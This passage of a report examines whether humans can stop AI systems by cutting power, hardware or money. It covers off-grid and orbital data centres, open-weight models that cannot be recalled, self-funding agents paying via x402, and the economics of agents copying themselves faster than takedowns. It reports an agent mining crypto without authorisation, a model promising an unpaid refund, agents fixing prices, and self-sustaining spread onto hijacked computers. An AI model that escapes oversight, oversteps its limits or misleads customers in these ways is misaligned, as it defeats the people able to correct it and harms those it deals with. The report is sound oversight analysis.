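A smaller group of sites uses on-site power as the main supply, so cutting off grid power would have little effect on them. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, from July 2026, cites the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge, which tracks 12 such projects with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. If all were completed, they would have roughly ten times the capacity of New Carlisle.

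Curtailment rules may encourage developers to build their own power plants. If new customers in PJM's area can avoid early curtailment by bringing their own generation, a developer that cannot tolerate interruptions has a reason to do so. The plant may still feed the grid, and regulators may welcome the extra supply, but the developer then depends less on the utility, just as Europe depended less on Russia once it had found other sources of gas.

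### One gas-powered campus

Suppose a 500-megawatt campus in west Texas has its own gas turbines, a pipeline to supply them, emergency diesel generators and no grid connection. An AI agent running there starts breaking into other companies' computers, and the operator does nothing. Could the pipeline company stop the agent?

1. Need: Yes. The turbines stop soon after the gas does, and the chips need the turbines.
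2. No substitute: Not at first. The diesel generators take over and burn about three million litres a day. If the operator tried to replace the pipeline with liquefied gas, it would need more than a hundred tanker trucks every day, so the condition probably holds once the diesel has run out.
3. Reach: Only if every copy of the agent is on this campus.
4. Timely knowledge: Probably not. The pipeline company can see how much gas the site burns, and the agent's break-ins have little effect on that.
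5. Will: Doubtful. The company has a contract to deliver gas and would lose a very large customer. It would probably wait for an order from a court or regulator.
6. Harm that ends with the supply: In part. The break-ins from this campus would stop, but stolen data would stay stolen.

A utility would have done about as badly on most of these points. The campus still depends on outsiders, since it has replaced the utility with a gas supplier. But the authorities have lost the power to curtail it under Texas's rules, which work through a grid connection that the campus does not have. To have the same power over the pipeline, a government would need other legal authority, and it would also have to plan for the diesel.

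The owner gains the most control, because its staff can now close the fuel valve and shut down the turbines as well as the servers. This could be useful if a different company is the operator. At Colossus 1, for example, SpaceXAI could step in if Anthropic failed to act. If a single company owns the campus, the turbines and the model, the best-informed people all answer to the same management.

Building the site also requires permits and equipment. Gas turbines need permits in the United States, although Newsroom America reports that xAI ran some at its Memphis campus without them and is still in court over it. Developers also have to deal with equipment makers. *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) describes an agreement for a Houston company to deliver and install on-site generators at one new campus. Officials could set safety conditions for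 an off-grid site before construction, when the developer still needs both permits and equipment.

### When on-site power fails

The first off-grid sites have run into difficulties. In July 2026, according to Axios, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus planned by Oracle as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. The decision could contribute to years of delay. The case shows that a single official can obstruct a site that has not yet secured its fuel supply, although no one was trying to control AI in this instance.

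A week later, a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already polluted the air, and residents complained of burning lungs and constant noise. Axios also cites reports that a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment. Colossus 1, which began with mobile gas turbines, now has a grid connection.

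Many developers do not know how to maintain a power plant. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that large power companies and engineering contractors are getting more calls from developers whose turbines have broken down and who have no staff able to fix them. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic named fuel prices and pipeline constraints among the risks of on-site gas. The owner of a private plant has to find the mechanics and fuel that a utility would arrange for a grid customer.

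We can't use these reports to compare how often off-grid sites and other sites fail, because a site that runs smoothly rarely makes the news. Developers will also get better at running off-grid sites. But so far, leaving the grid has made these sites more dependent on skilled people, which counts against the idea that a private power plant makes an AI system self-sufficient.

### Data centres in orbit

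Some companies want to put data centres in orbit. A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, so it needs neither a utility nor a gas supplier. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, and later ran and trained small language models on it. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres.

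The planned systems are many thousands of times larger than the early hardware. A site like New Carlisle uses as much power as about 800,000 H100s. To match it in orbit, engineers would have to launch the chips, their solar panels, and radiators large enough to get rid of the heat.

If they succeeded, nobody could stop the machines by withholding fuel. The operator could still send a command to switch them off, and other countries could still track the satellites and perhaps sabotage them. People would also still have to build and launch every replacement. The operator of a site on the ground can send a technician to unplug the machines when the software stops responding, but a satellite's operator would have to rely on the radio link.

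## Models that run on hardware no operator controls

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model almost three times the size of Kimi K2.5. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, it still planned to release the weights by 27 July so that other organisations could host and modify the model. Moonshot cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy, as it can a customer of its own service.

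Chip registries and curtailment orders target large sites, which developers need mainly for training. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and some models can run on a phone, computer, vehicle or robot instead of in a data centre, which is called edge deployment. Each of these machines still has an operator who can switch it off, but no single operator controls them all. The condition of reach therefore fails, because nobody can withhold anything from every copy.

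### A file that nobody can recall

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines closed-weight models as those that people can use only through an interface the developer controls. If a customer uses one for fraud, the developer can end that customer's access by closing the account. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, change the licence or go to court, but none of these steps deletes the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also has no logs from those copies, so it can't find out promptly what they are being used for.

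Developers also train copies of a model into new ones. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists a version of Kimi K3 that the company Fireworks trained to reason more briefly, and a version of Alibaba's small model Qwen 3.8 27B that Nous Research trained further. Even if Moonshot found a dangerous fault in Kimi K3 and persuaded every website to delete the model, Fireworks's version would remain and might well have the same fault.

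Safeguards are hard to enforce for the same reason. A company that runs a closed model can put filters around it and update them when someone finds a way through. Those filters do not come with a downloaded model, and whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks it was given in tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack with planted instructions than other Chinese open models.

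A developer can still remove a dangerous ability before release. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately made it worse at this. Unlike a filter, this protection is part of the weights, though someone with enough skill and compute might train the ability back in.

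A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo the release. Before releasing them, it therefore has to decide whether it can accept everything people might do with the model for years afterwards, including with tools that don't exist yet.

### How much memory a model needs

Having the file is only useful to someone with a machine that can hold it. The memory needed for the weights is

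$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per parameter. To save space, people then round each one to 8 or 4 bits, which is known as quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so some precision is lost, but the model usually still works well. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

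$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 4}{8} = 35 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes},$$

or 35 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. A trillion parameters need 500 GB.

Actual files are somewhat larger. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, the formula gives 152 GB at 4 bits, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the size as 167 GB. Part of the difference is probably because developers keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

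This table applies the formula to models available in late 2026, using model sizes from Raschka and Willison. A gaming GPU here has 32 GB of memory and a Rubin GPU has 288 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI's small model | 1.7 billion | 0.9 GB | A phone |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming GPU |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 304 billion | 152 GB | Six gaming GPUs or one Rubin GPU |
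| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two Rubin GPUs |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Five Rubin GPUs |

These figures don't include working memory, which stores intermediate results for the text processed so far. Raschka puts this at 64 kibibytes per token (word fragment) for Nous Research's version of Qwen 3.8 27B, which can handle up to 262,144 tokens at once. At full length, that comes to about 17 GB, more than the weights. The total of 31 GB only just fits on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on one even before processing any text.

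### Small models that learn from large ones

Quantisation makes a model smaller. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers so that it learns to imitate results it could not have reached through ordinary training.

In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train several smaller ones based on other companies' models. In data published by Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. Both models need the same 16 GB of memory when stored at 4 bits per parameter.

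Small models have continued to improve quickly. According to Willison, in August 2026 Qwen 3.8 27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) on a widely used index of general ability. Osman (2026) forecast in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that a single RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. An RTX 5090 running Qwen 3.8 27B already comes close to that level on this one index.

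In its latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top gaming GPU, then under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The 2026 results are roughly in line with this. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 eight months after GPT-5.2's release. This comparison combines two different sets of tests, so it is only a rough check. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in everyday use may be longer.

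Phones can run much smaller models. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models fits in about 1.5 GB and produces more than 60 word fragments a second on small devices. Such a model can summarise a letter on a phone in flight mode, so neither cutting the network connection nor anything that happened at Google would stop it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

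The lag is shorter when models of any size are counted. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each leading open model. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

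| What the comparison covers | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open model, general ability | Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Best American open model, general ability | Raschka, December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Leading open models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, slightly older models | AISI, 2026 | 4–7 months |
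| Models that fit on one gaming GPU | Epoch AI, August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The cybersecurity figure matters most for an AI system that might break into other computers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI made the comparison before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, but we can't assume that Kimi shortened the lag in hacking to three months, because Moonshot had weakened the model's hacking ability.

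Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public test data, but eight to ten months on those with private test data, which developers cannot train on. When Epoch AI tried six models on work from its own office, the open ones struggled even with clearly defined tasks.

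The lag could grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this would affect many of the models people can download.

A developer's control over a new ability lasts roughly as long as the lag. Suppose a closed model released in January 2027 is the first that can do some dangerous task. While only closed models can do it, a few companies can refuse to let anyone try. If current lags hold, an open model that can do it will appear between about April and August 2027, and one that runs on a gaming computer between about July 2027 and January 2028. Defenders can use those months to prepare, for instance by fixing the flaws that the closed model finds.

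An open model can do damage even if it is behind the best models. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when researchers found that it could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Their October report is listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Running on sunlight

A machine that nobody can cut off also needs a source of electricity that nobody else controls. Solar panels are the obvious choice for a small one. A panel in a sunny place averages about 20% of its rated output over day and night, a share called its capacity factor. A computer that draws 400 watts all day and night therefore needs panels rated at

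$$\frac{400\text{ W}}{0.2} = 2{,}000\text{ W},$$

or 2 kilowatts, which is five ordinary panels. To get through 16 hours without useful sun it needs 6.4 kilowatt-hours of storage, about half of a typical home battery. A week of cloud would take much more, and in northern Europe, where the capacity factor is closer to 10%, the owner would need twice as many panels.

By the same calculation, a 10-kilowatt server would need 50 kilowatts of panels, which would cover roughly a tennis court. The server would use 160 kilowatt-hours in those 16 hours, about as much as a dozen home batteries store.

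NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so a computer with one might draw 700 watts at full load and need 3.5 kilowatts of solar panels, which is an ordinary rooftop system. A DGX B300 has enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits and needs about 180 panels, which could fit on the roof of a farm building or warehouse. It would not need the gas turbines and pipelines of a large off-grid site.

If the owner had installed batteries and equipment that works without the grid, a utility could not stop either machine by disconnecting the building, but the owner could still unplug it.

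### On board robots and vehicles

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, so braking cannot depend on a reply from a distant data centre. The car also has to keep working in tunnels, where it can lose its connection. Driverless cars therefore run their driving models on onboard computers.

Some robot makers do the same. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs entirely on the robot. That year the company Figure described a humanoid robot with two models on board. One has seven billion parameters and works out what to do from camera images and spoken instructions, while a much smaller one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. The larger model's parameters would take up only 3.5 GB if each were stored at 4 bits.

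Computers built for robots can hold far bigger models than that. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in 2025, has 128 GB of memory and draws at most 130 watts. It could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with plenty of room left. Two solar panels would supply that much power on average, and the 60 kilowatt-hour battery of a parked electric car could run the computer for 19 days. Moving the car or a robot's limbs takes much more energy than running the model.

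Models are also getting better at the kind of reasoning robots need. Epoch AI tests them on photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. The test involves no physical assembly, so it does not show that a robot could put the furniture together.

A manufacturer may still be able to stop a robot whose model runs on board. Many manufacturers keep a data connection to their machines for software updates, and they can use it to stop a whole fleet at once. This works only while the machine is connected and its software still accepts the command. An owner who replaces the manufacturer's software with an open-weight model may remove both the connection and the software's ability to accept the command. The physical switches that some participants in RAND's exercise suggested would work without a connection,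 but only for someone standing next to the machine.

### Slow machines and their owners

The best models still need data-centre hardware. Even the best open model needs a server that few individuals could afford, though plenty of companies and universities could buy one. People without a suitable machine can rent one, and an AI agent with its own money might do so too.

Someone could try to run a large model on a cheap machine by keeping most of the weights on a drive and reading them as needed, but this would be very slow. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* explains that many large models use only some of their parameters for each word fragment. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters determines its speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. A fast consumer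 drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so each fragment would take about five seconds, or somewhat less if the computer kept the most-used weights in memory. An agent that needed a million fragments for a task would take about two months.

A smaller model avoids this problem. Intelligibberish reports that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 produces more than 30 fragments a second on a gaming GPU with 24 GB, so it could produce a million in about nine hours. But the model is weaker, and one gaming computer can do only a tiny part of the work of a data centre that runs thousands of copies at once. A system would need a great many such computers to act on a large scale.

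Each of these machines has an owner, who can unplug it if they know what it is running. A gaming computer at full load uses about 17 kilowatt-hours a day, more than a typical European household. Its owner would probably notice the fan noise, and certainly the higher electricity bill. A small model on an already busy office server would be much easier to miss.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in a laboratory study that an open-weight system could sustain itself on computers it had taken over. The owners of such computers would supply its electricity without having agreed to, and could not refuse until they found out.

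Each owner of a computer running a copy of the model can shut down only their own machine, and Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down every copy could be impossible. Companies that make operating systems and antivirus software might be able to stop more copies, because they can send an update to millions of computers at once. They would first need a reliable way to recognise the model, and their updates would not reach computers that were offline or whose owners had turned updates off.

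## Agents that can pay for their own computing

An agent on a rented server runs only while someone pays for it, so it often stops without anyone deciding to stop it. Its operator loses interest, the bank card on the account expires, and a few weeks later the hosting company suspends the service. This is an unusual form of control because it doesn't require anyone to notice harm or be willing to act.

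This was never a complete safeguard, since a large company can pay for a forgotten server for years if nobody questions the small charge. But it did eventually stop most abandoned systems.

Agentic payments, which an AI agent makes itself with or without a person approving each one, weaken this form of control. An agent with its own money can keep running after its operator's card expires until that money runs out, which may never happen if the agent earns enough. Stopping it then depends again on someone finding it in time and being willing to shut it down.

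Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path from an ordinary agent to one that needs no sponsor into four levels:

1. A sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, money and computing, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent holds money and earns enough to cover its costs, but it runs on one host, which can shut it down whatever its balance.
3. The agent rents more servers and copies itself to them, so no single host can stop it.
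4. The agent also changes its own code and methods when platforms block it or its income falls.

An agent at the second level can keep running after its operator stops paying. To do so, it must be able to earn and spend money, and so far the technology for spending is much more developed.

### Paying without an account

The best-known system for this is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers reserved the code in 1997, but it went unused because fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic.

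x402 normally uses a stablecoin instead of a card. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The agent's wallet is essentially a secret key. Whoever holds the key can sign payments from the matching address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

Say an agent that plans deliveries wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Coinbase's *How it works* describes the sequence:

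1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and gives the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks an intermediary, known as a facilitator, to check the payment.
5. If the payment is valid, the server prepares the forecast.
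6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, which records the transfer, and tells the server that it has gone through.
7. The server sends the forecast.

All this takes about a second. The facilitator cannot redirect the money, because the agent's signature covers the payment details. Cloudflare's *x402* explains that the facilitator never holds the funds, and that the buyer needs only a wallet, with no account or password. The seller therefore sees no name, just a wallet address that could belong to a company, a student or an agent whose operator disappeared months ago.

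An agent with a wallet cannot always spend the money freely. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, note that some platforms manage the wallets of their customers' agents and refill them from one central fund. A platform that holds the keys can refuse to sign a payment. If only the agent has the key, its operator can stop adding money but cannot take back what is already there.

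### Tying a purchase to a person

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses shops' main worry about agents, which is that they cannot tell whether anyone authorised an agent's purchase. AP2's developers point out that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy". AP2 attaches mandates to the purchase, digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay.

Suppose someone wants an agent to buy a coffee grinder for under €60 while they are at work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, they first approve those limits on a screen that no language model controls. The signed limits also specify the agent's own key. When the agent finds a grinder for €52, the shop signs the order and the agent signs its acceptance. The shop checks the order against the limits, and the company that supplies the card or account details checks the payment before releasing them.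 These checks must run in ordinary code. If a malicious web page leads the agent to try to buy a €400 espresso machine instead, the purchase fails.

AP2 also has a mode in which the person sees and signs the exact order. In both modes, the agent's authority starts with a signature from outside the agent. The specification recommends that limits signed in advance expire as soon as the task allows. An agent with an expired mandate cannot buy anything until someone renews it, which restores much of the protection of being able to stop an AI by not paying its bill. This works only with sellers that require a mandate.

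Other schemes build on existing shops and cards. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets people complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, has released a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies handling a card payment look up what the customer had authorised. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, is using AP2 as one starting point for its specifications, in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

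| Scheme | What authorises the payment | Does it need an identified person? |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | A signature from the agent's wallet | No |
| AP2, person present | A signature on the exact order | Someone must approve it; the bank or card company normally knows who |
| AP2, person absent | A signature on limits, then the agent's signature on the order | The same, but only in advance |
| ACP | A person who completes the purchase in a conversation | Normally, through the payment method |
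| Card networks | A card issued to a customer | Yes, the cardholder |

A person could give an agent a card in their own name and forget about it, so the card doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching. But the card company would know whom to ask if something went wrong, and the card would eventually expire. An agent could avoid both of these limits by finding a seller that accepts x402.

### Real purchases and manufactured ones

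*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analysis company Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The total rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% were for less than ten cents.

Most of these payments were probably not genuine purchases. An operator can create a thousand wallets, have them all pay a seller it owns, and then send the money back to the wallets. This costs the operator almost nothing because facilitators cover the network fees. Each payment looks exactly like a real one.

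Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money left the payer's own group of wallets. They examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, because the payer paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which could be a platform's internal bookkeeping. Of the $44.1 million, at most $20.3 million could have been independent trade. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, because most recipients are anonymous.

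A real purchase need not involve AI either, because a simple script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge (2026) makes this point in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study from TRM Labs, another blockchain-analysis company. Hodge first removed payments that did not look like trade. Of the rest, between 0.6% and 7.5% by value seemed to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. Hodge treated varied prices as a sign of an agent, so the estimate probably misses agents that buy the same thing repeatedly.

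Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) has a much larger headline figure because it counts every payment of the same technical form. A single contract for moving money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value. Two repetitive flows made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In one, a wallet made a purchase from the same address every third of a second for 52 days.

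| Count | Period and coverage | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025–June 2026, Base | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million in independent trade |
| Hodge | From May 2025, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $25.6 million in likely trade, of which $0.15–1.9 million from agents |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025–April 2026 | Higher, but not directly comparable | $15.0 million without known test and wash traffic |
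| Bitquery | August 2026, five blockchains | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the one contract, still mostly not agents |

Wash traffic is payments people make to themselves to inflate the numbers. The screened totals differ because each team removed different things, but the market is very small by any of them. Visa alone, by comparison, processes about $14.5 trillion a year, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

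The source of an agent's money matters more for human control than the total amount. Chainalysis found that around 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, which it interprets as developers paying for continuing work. Some of those deposits could be earnings, but if Chainalysis is right, most of these agents can spend without permission but still run out of money when a developer stops refilling the wallet.

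### An agent built to earn or stop

In February 2026 a team called Conway Research attracted attention with software designed to run an agent without a developer paying for its computing. *Automaton* describes an agent that creates its own wallet when it first starts, receives an initial instruction from its creator and then works in a continuous loop. The agent has to earn the money for its computing itself.

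The agent uses the best models available when it has plenty of money. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. Close to zero it looks for "any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a copy of itself on that server.

The software's rules rank avoiding harm above survival and allow only honest work. The project describes them as unchangeable, but they are still instructions that a language model can break, and a nearly empty wallet gives it an incentive to do so. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports a more basic objection from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI.

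There is very little evidence that any of these agents supports itself. Conway Research's description includes no earnings figures. The project's founder, Sigil Wen, said in an interview that thousands of agents were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), but he also said they were using up $1,000 of server credits within minutes, which shows spending rather than income. Bankless wrote that the project's computing service had yet to be verified as able to deliver at any meaningful scale, and there is no independent evidence that an Automaton has covered its costs for long. The software also has a command that lets the creator add money, so an agent may survive without earning anything.

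The agents were also less independent of people than the project's slogans suggest. They ran on Conway Cloud, the team's own service, which sold servers and access to models for stablecoins without requiring a human account. Wen bought more machines for the service. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on the exchange OKX, adds that requests to the models and much of the payment system passed through Conway's closed servers. The post is a weak source, but this claim fits the project's own description.

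An Automaton with money could have kept running after its creator walked away. Conway Research could have stopped every agent on its service at once, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have refused to supply the models they controlled. But the service also offered Kimi K2.5, which another host could have supplied because its weights are open.

### How an agent might earn money

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. The projects included architectural design and 3D modelling, which are harder for agents than short programming tasks. That result is from 2025, so it probably understates what current agents can earn. Qu and colleagues also point out that most tests measure whether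 an agent finished the work but not what it spent on the attempt.

Some experiments have measured whether agents can run a small business at a profit. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost. Later that year, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss became rare. In Andon Labs' simulation of a year in the vending-machine business, the best model of February 2026 turned $500 into about $8,000, though it also promised a refund that it never paid. In a separate version where agents compete, the same model fixed prices with its rivals. These results suggest that agents can make a profit under favourable conditions, but they do not show that an agent could find its own customers and support itself for a year. The office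 shop also needed people to stock its shelves.

An agent can also try to earn money dishonestly. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, a research team affiliated with Alibaba found that an agent called ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. Mining means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and the attempt set off the team's security alarms. The researchers then tightened its restrictions and changed its training.

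The incident shows that an agent can come across a way of turning computing into money without being asked to look for one, though it does not show that the agent wanted money to keep itself running. Mining on rented chips usually loses money because the rent exceeds the value of the coins. It can be profitable if someone else pays for the chips, so an agent using stolen computing can profit much more easily than one that pays its own bills.

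### What it costs to keep going

To reach Qu and colleagues' second level, an agent's expected income over some period, $E[R]$, has to cover five kinds of cost:

$$E[R] \ge M + D + S + F + W.$$

Here the costs are $M$ for running the model, $D$ for tools and data, $S$ for rented servers, $F$ for transaction fees, and $W$ for repeating failed work.

For a large model, the first cost dominates. Eight rented chips at $2.50 an hour each cost

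$$8 \times 2.50 \times 24 \times 30 = \$14{,}400$$

over 30 days. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, and a difference of 50 cents an hour changes this bill by $2,880. At $5 an hour it would double to $28,800.

Most agents don't need eight chips to themselves because they can buy access to a model that a company runs for many customers. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about one dollar an hour for some configurations of MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model from early 2026.

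| How the agent gets a model | Cost per hour | Cost over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rented chips at $5 each | $40 | $28,800 |
| Eight rented chips at $2.50 each | $20 | $14,400 |
| One rented chip at $2.50, for a small model | $2.50 | $1,800 |
| Paid access to a cheap model, in constant use | About $1 | About $720 |

Eight chips can serve many copies of an agent at once. Twenty copies sharing the $14,400 would pay $720 each, the same as they would pay for model access. Renting chips therefore makes sense only for more than twenty copies, or if the company selling model access might cut them off.

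With $5 for a small server and $35 for data and tools, an agent with paid access would need $760 a month. If it sold answers over x402 at one cent each and paid Coinbase's fee of a tenth of a cent per payment, it would keep 0.9 cents per sale. It would have to make

$$\frac{760}{0.009} \approx 84{,}000$$

sales, or almost two a minute, day and night. With eight chips at $2.50 it would need about 1.6 million. On Base, the median seller took in $2.50 in the whole of August 2026, according to Bitquery. Only 95 of the roughly 80,000 sellers active in July had received as many as 1,000 payments that month.

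Larger jobs look more promising. Two freelance projects at $400 each would cover the month's $760 cost. If clients paid for only 2.5% of the agent's attempts, as in the freelance test, each attempt would earn $10 on average and the agent would need 76 of them. At a success rate of 20%, it would need about ten. Such an improvement in reliability could make an unprofitable agent profitable, although clients might stop hiring an agent that failed four times out of five. The blog-writing agent's $200 a week would come to about $860 in 30 days, which would cover the cost if the income lasted, but one week of sales is too little to judge that.

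An agent may need savings even if its income covers its costs on average. If a client pays at the end of the month and the hosting company charges in advance, the agent has to pay for that month's computing before it gets paid.

### What it takes to multiply

An agent that breaks even can persist, but each extra copy has to earn more than it costs. Suppose an agent's customers pay it $2,000 a month. If one copy costs $760 a month, the surplus is $1,240. A second copy that serves the same customers adds $760 in costs and no income, so the surplus falls to $480.

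A person who owned both copies would switch one off. But if each copy had its own wallet and half the customers, each would earn $1,000 and could keep running. Adding a third copy would cut each one's income to about $667, less than it needs. Agents that do not answer to an owner could therefore multiply further than an owner would allow, until there were too few customers to support another copy. Copies that found new customers could keep multiplying for longer.

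Copying also takes time, because the first agent has to save up. At a surplus of $1,240 a month, it would need about 18 days to set aside one month's costs for a copy. Qu and colleagues express the resulting race as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

meaning that a line of agents lasts if new copies appear faster than people remove them. If hosts closed each copy's account after ten days on average, a line that needed 18 days to produce a new one would die out. The hosts would not have to find every copy at the same moment, but they would have to keep looking.

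### Who can still refuse

Several groups of people can still interfere with an agent that pays its own way.

Stablecoin issuance is the most concentrated part of the payment system. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, whose issuer, the American company Circle, can block any address from sending or receiving it. In 2022 Circle froze more than $75,000 in USDC at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet itself, but an agent whose address Circle has blocked would still have its key and be unable to move its USDC.

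Facilitators can also refuse payments, as Coinbase's service does when they fail its checks against sanctions lists and other risk data. CryptoSlate expects political pressure to concentrate on the companies that run such services. However, Coinbase also says that anyone may run a facilitator, so an agent that one refuses can look for a seller that uses another. The choice may be narrower in practice, because Bitquery found that 20 wallets relayed nine out of ten payments on Base in August 2026, and that a single wallet had funded all of them. Whoever runs that system could block most of the traffic, but Bitquery could not identify them, which would make it difficult to send them a court order.

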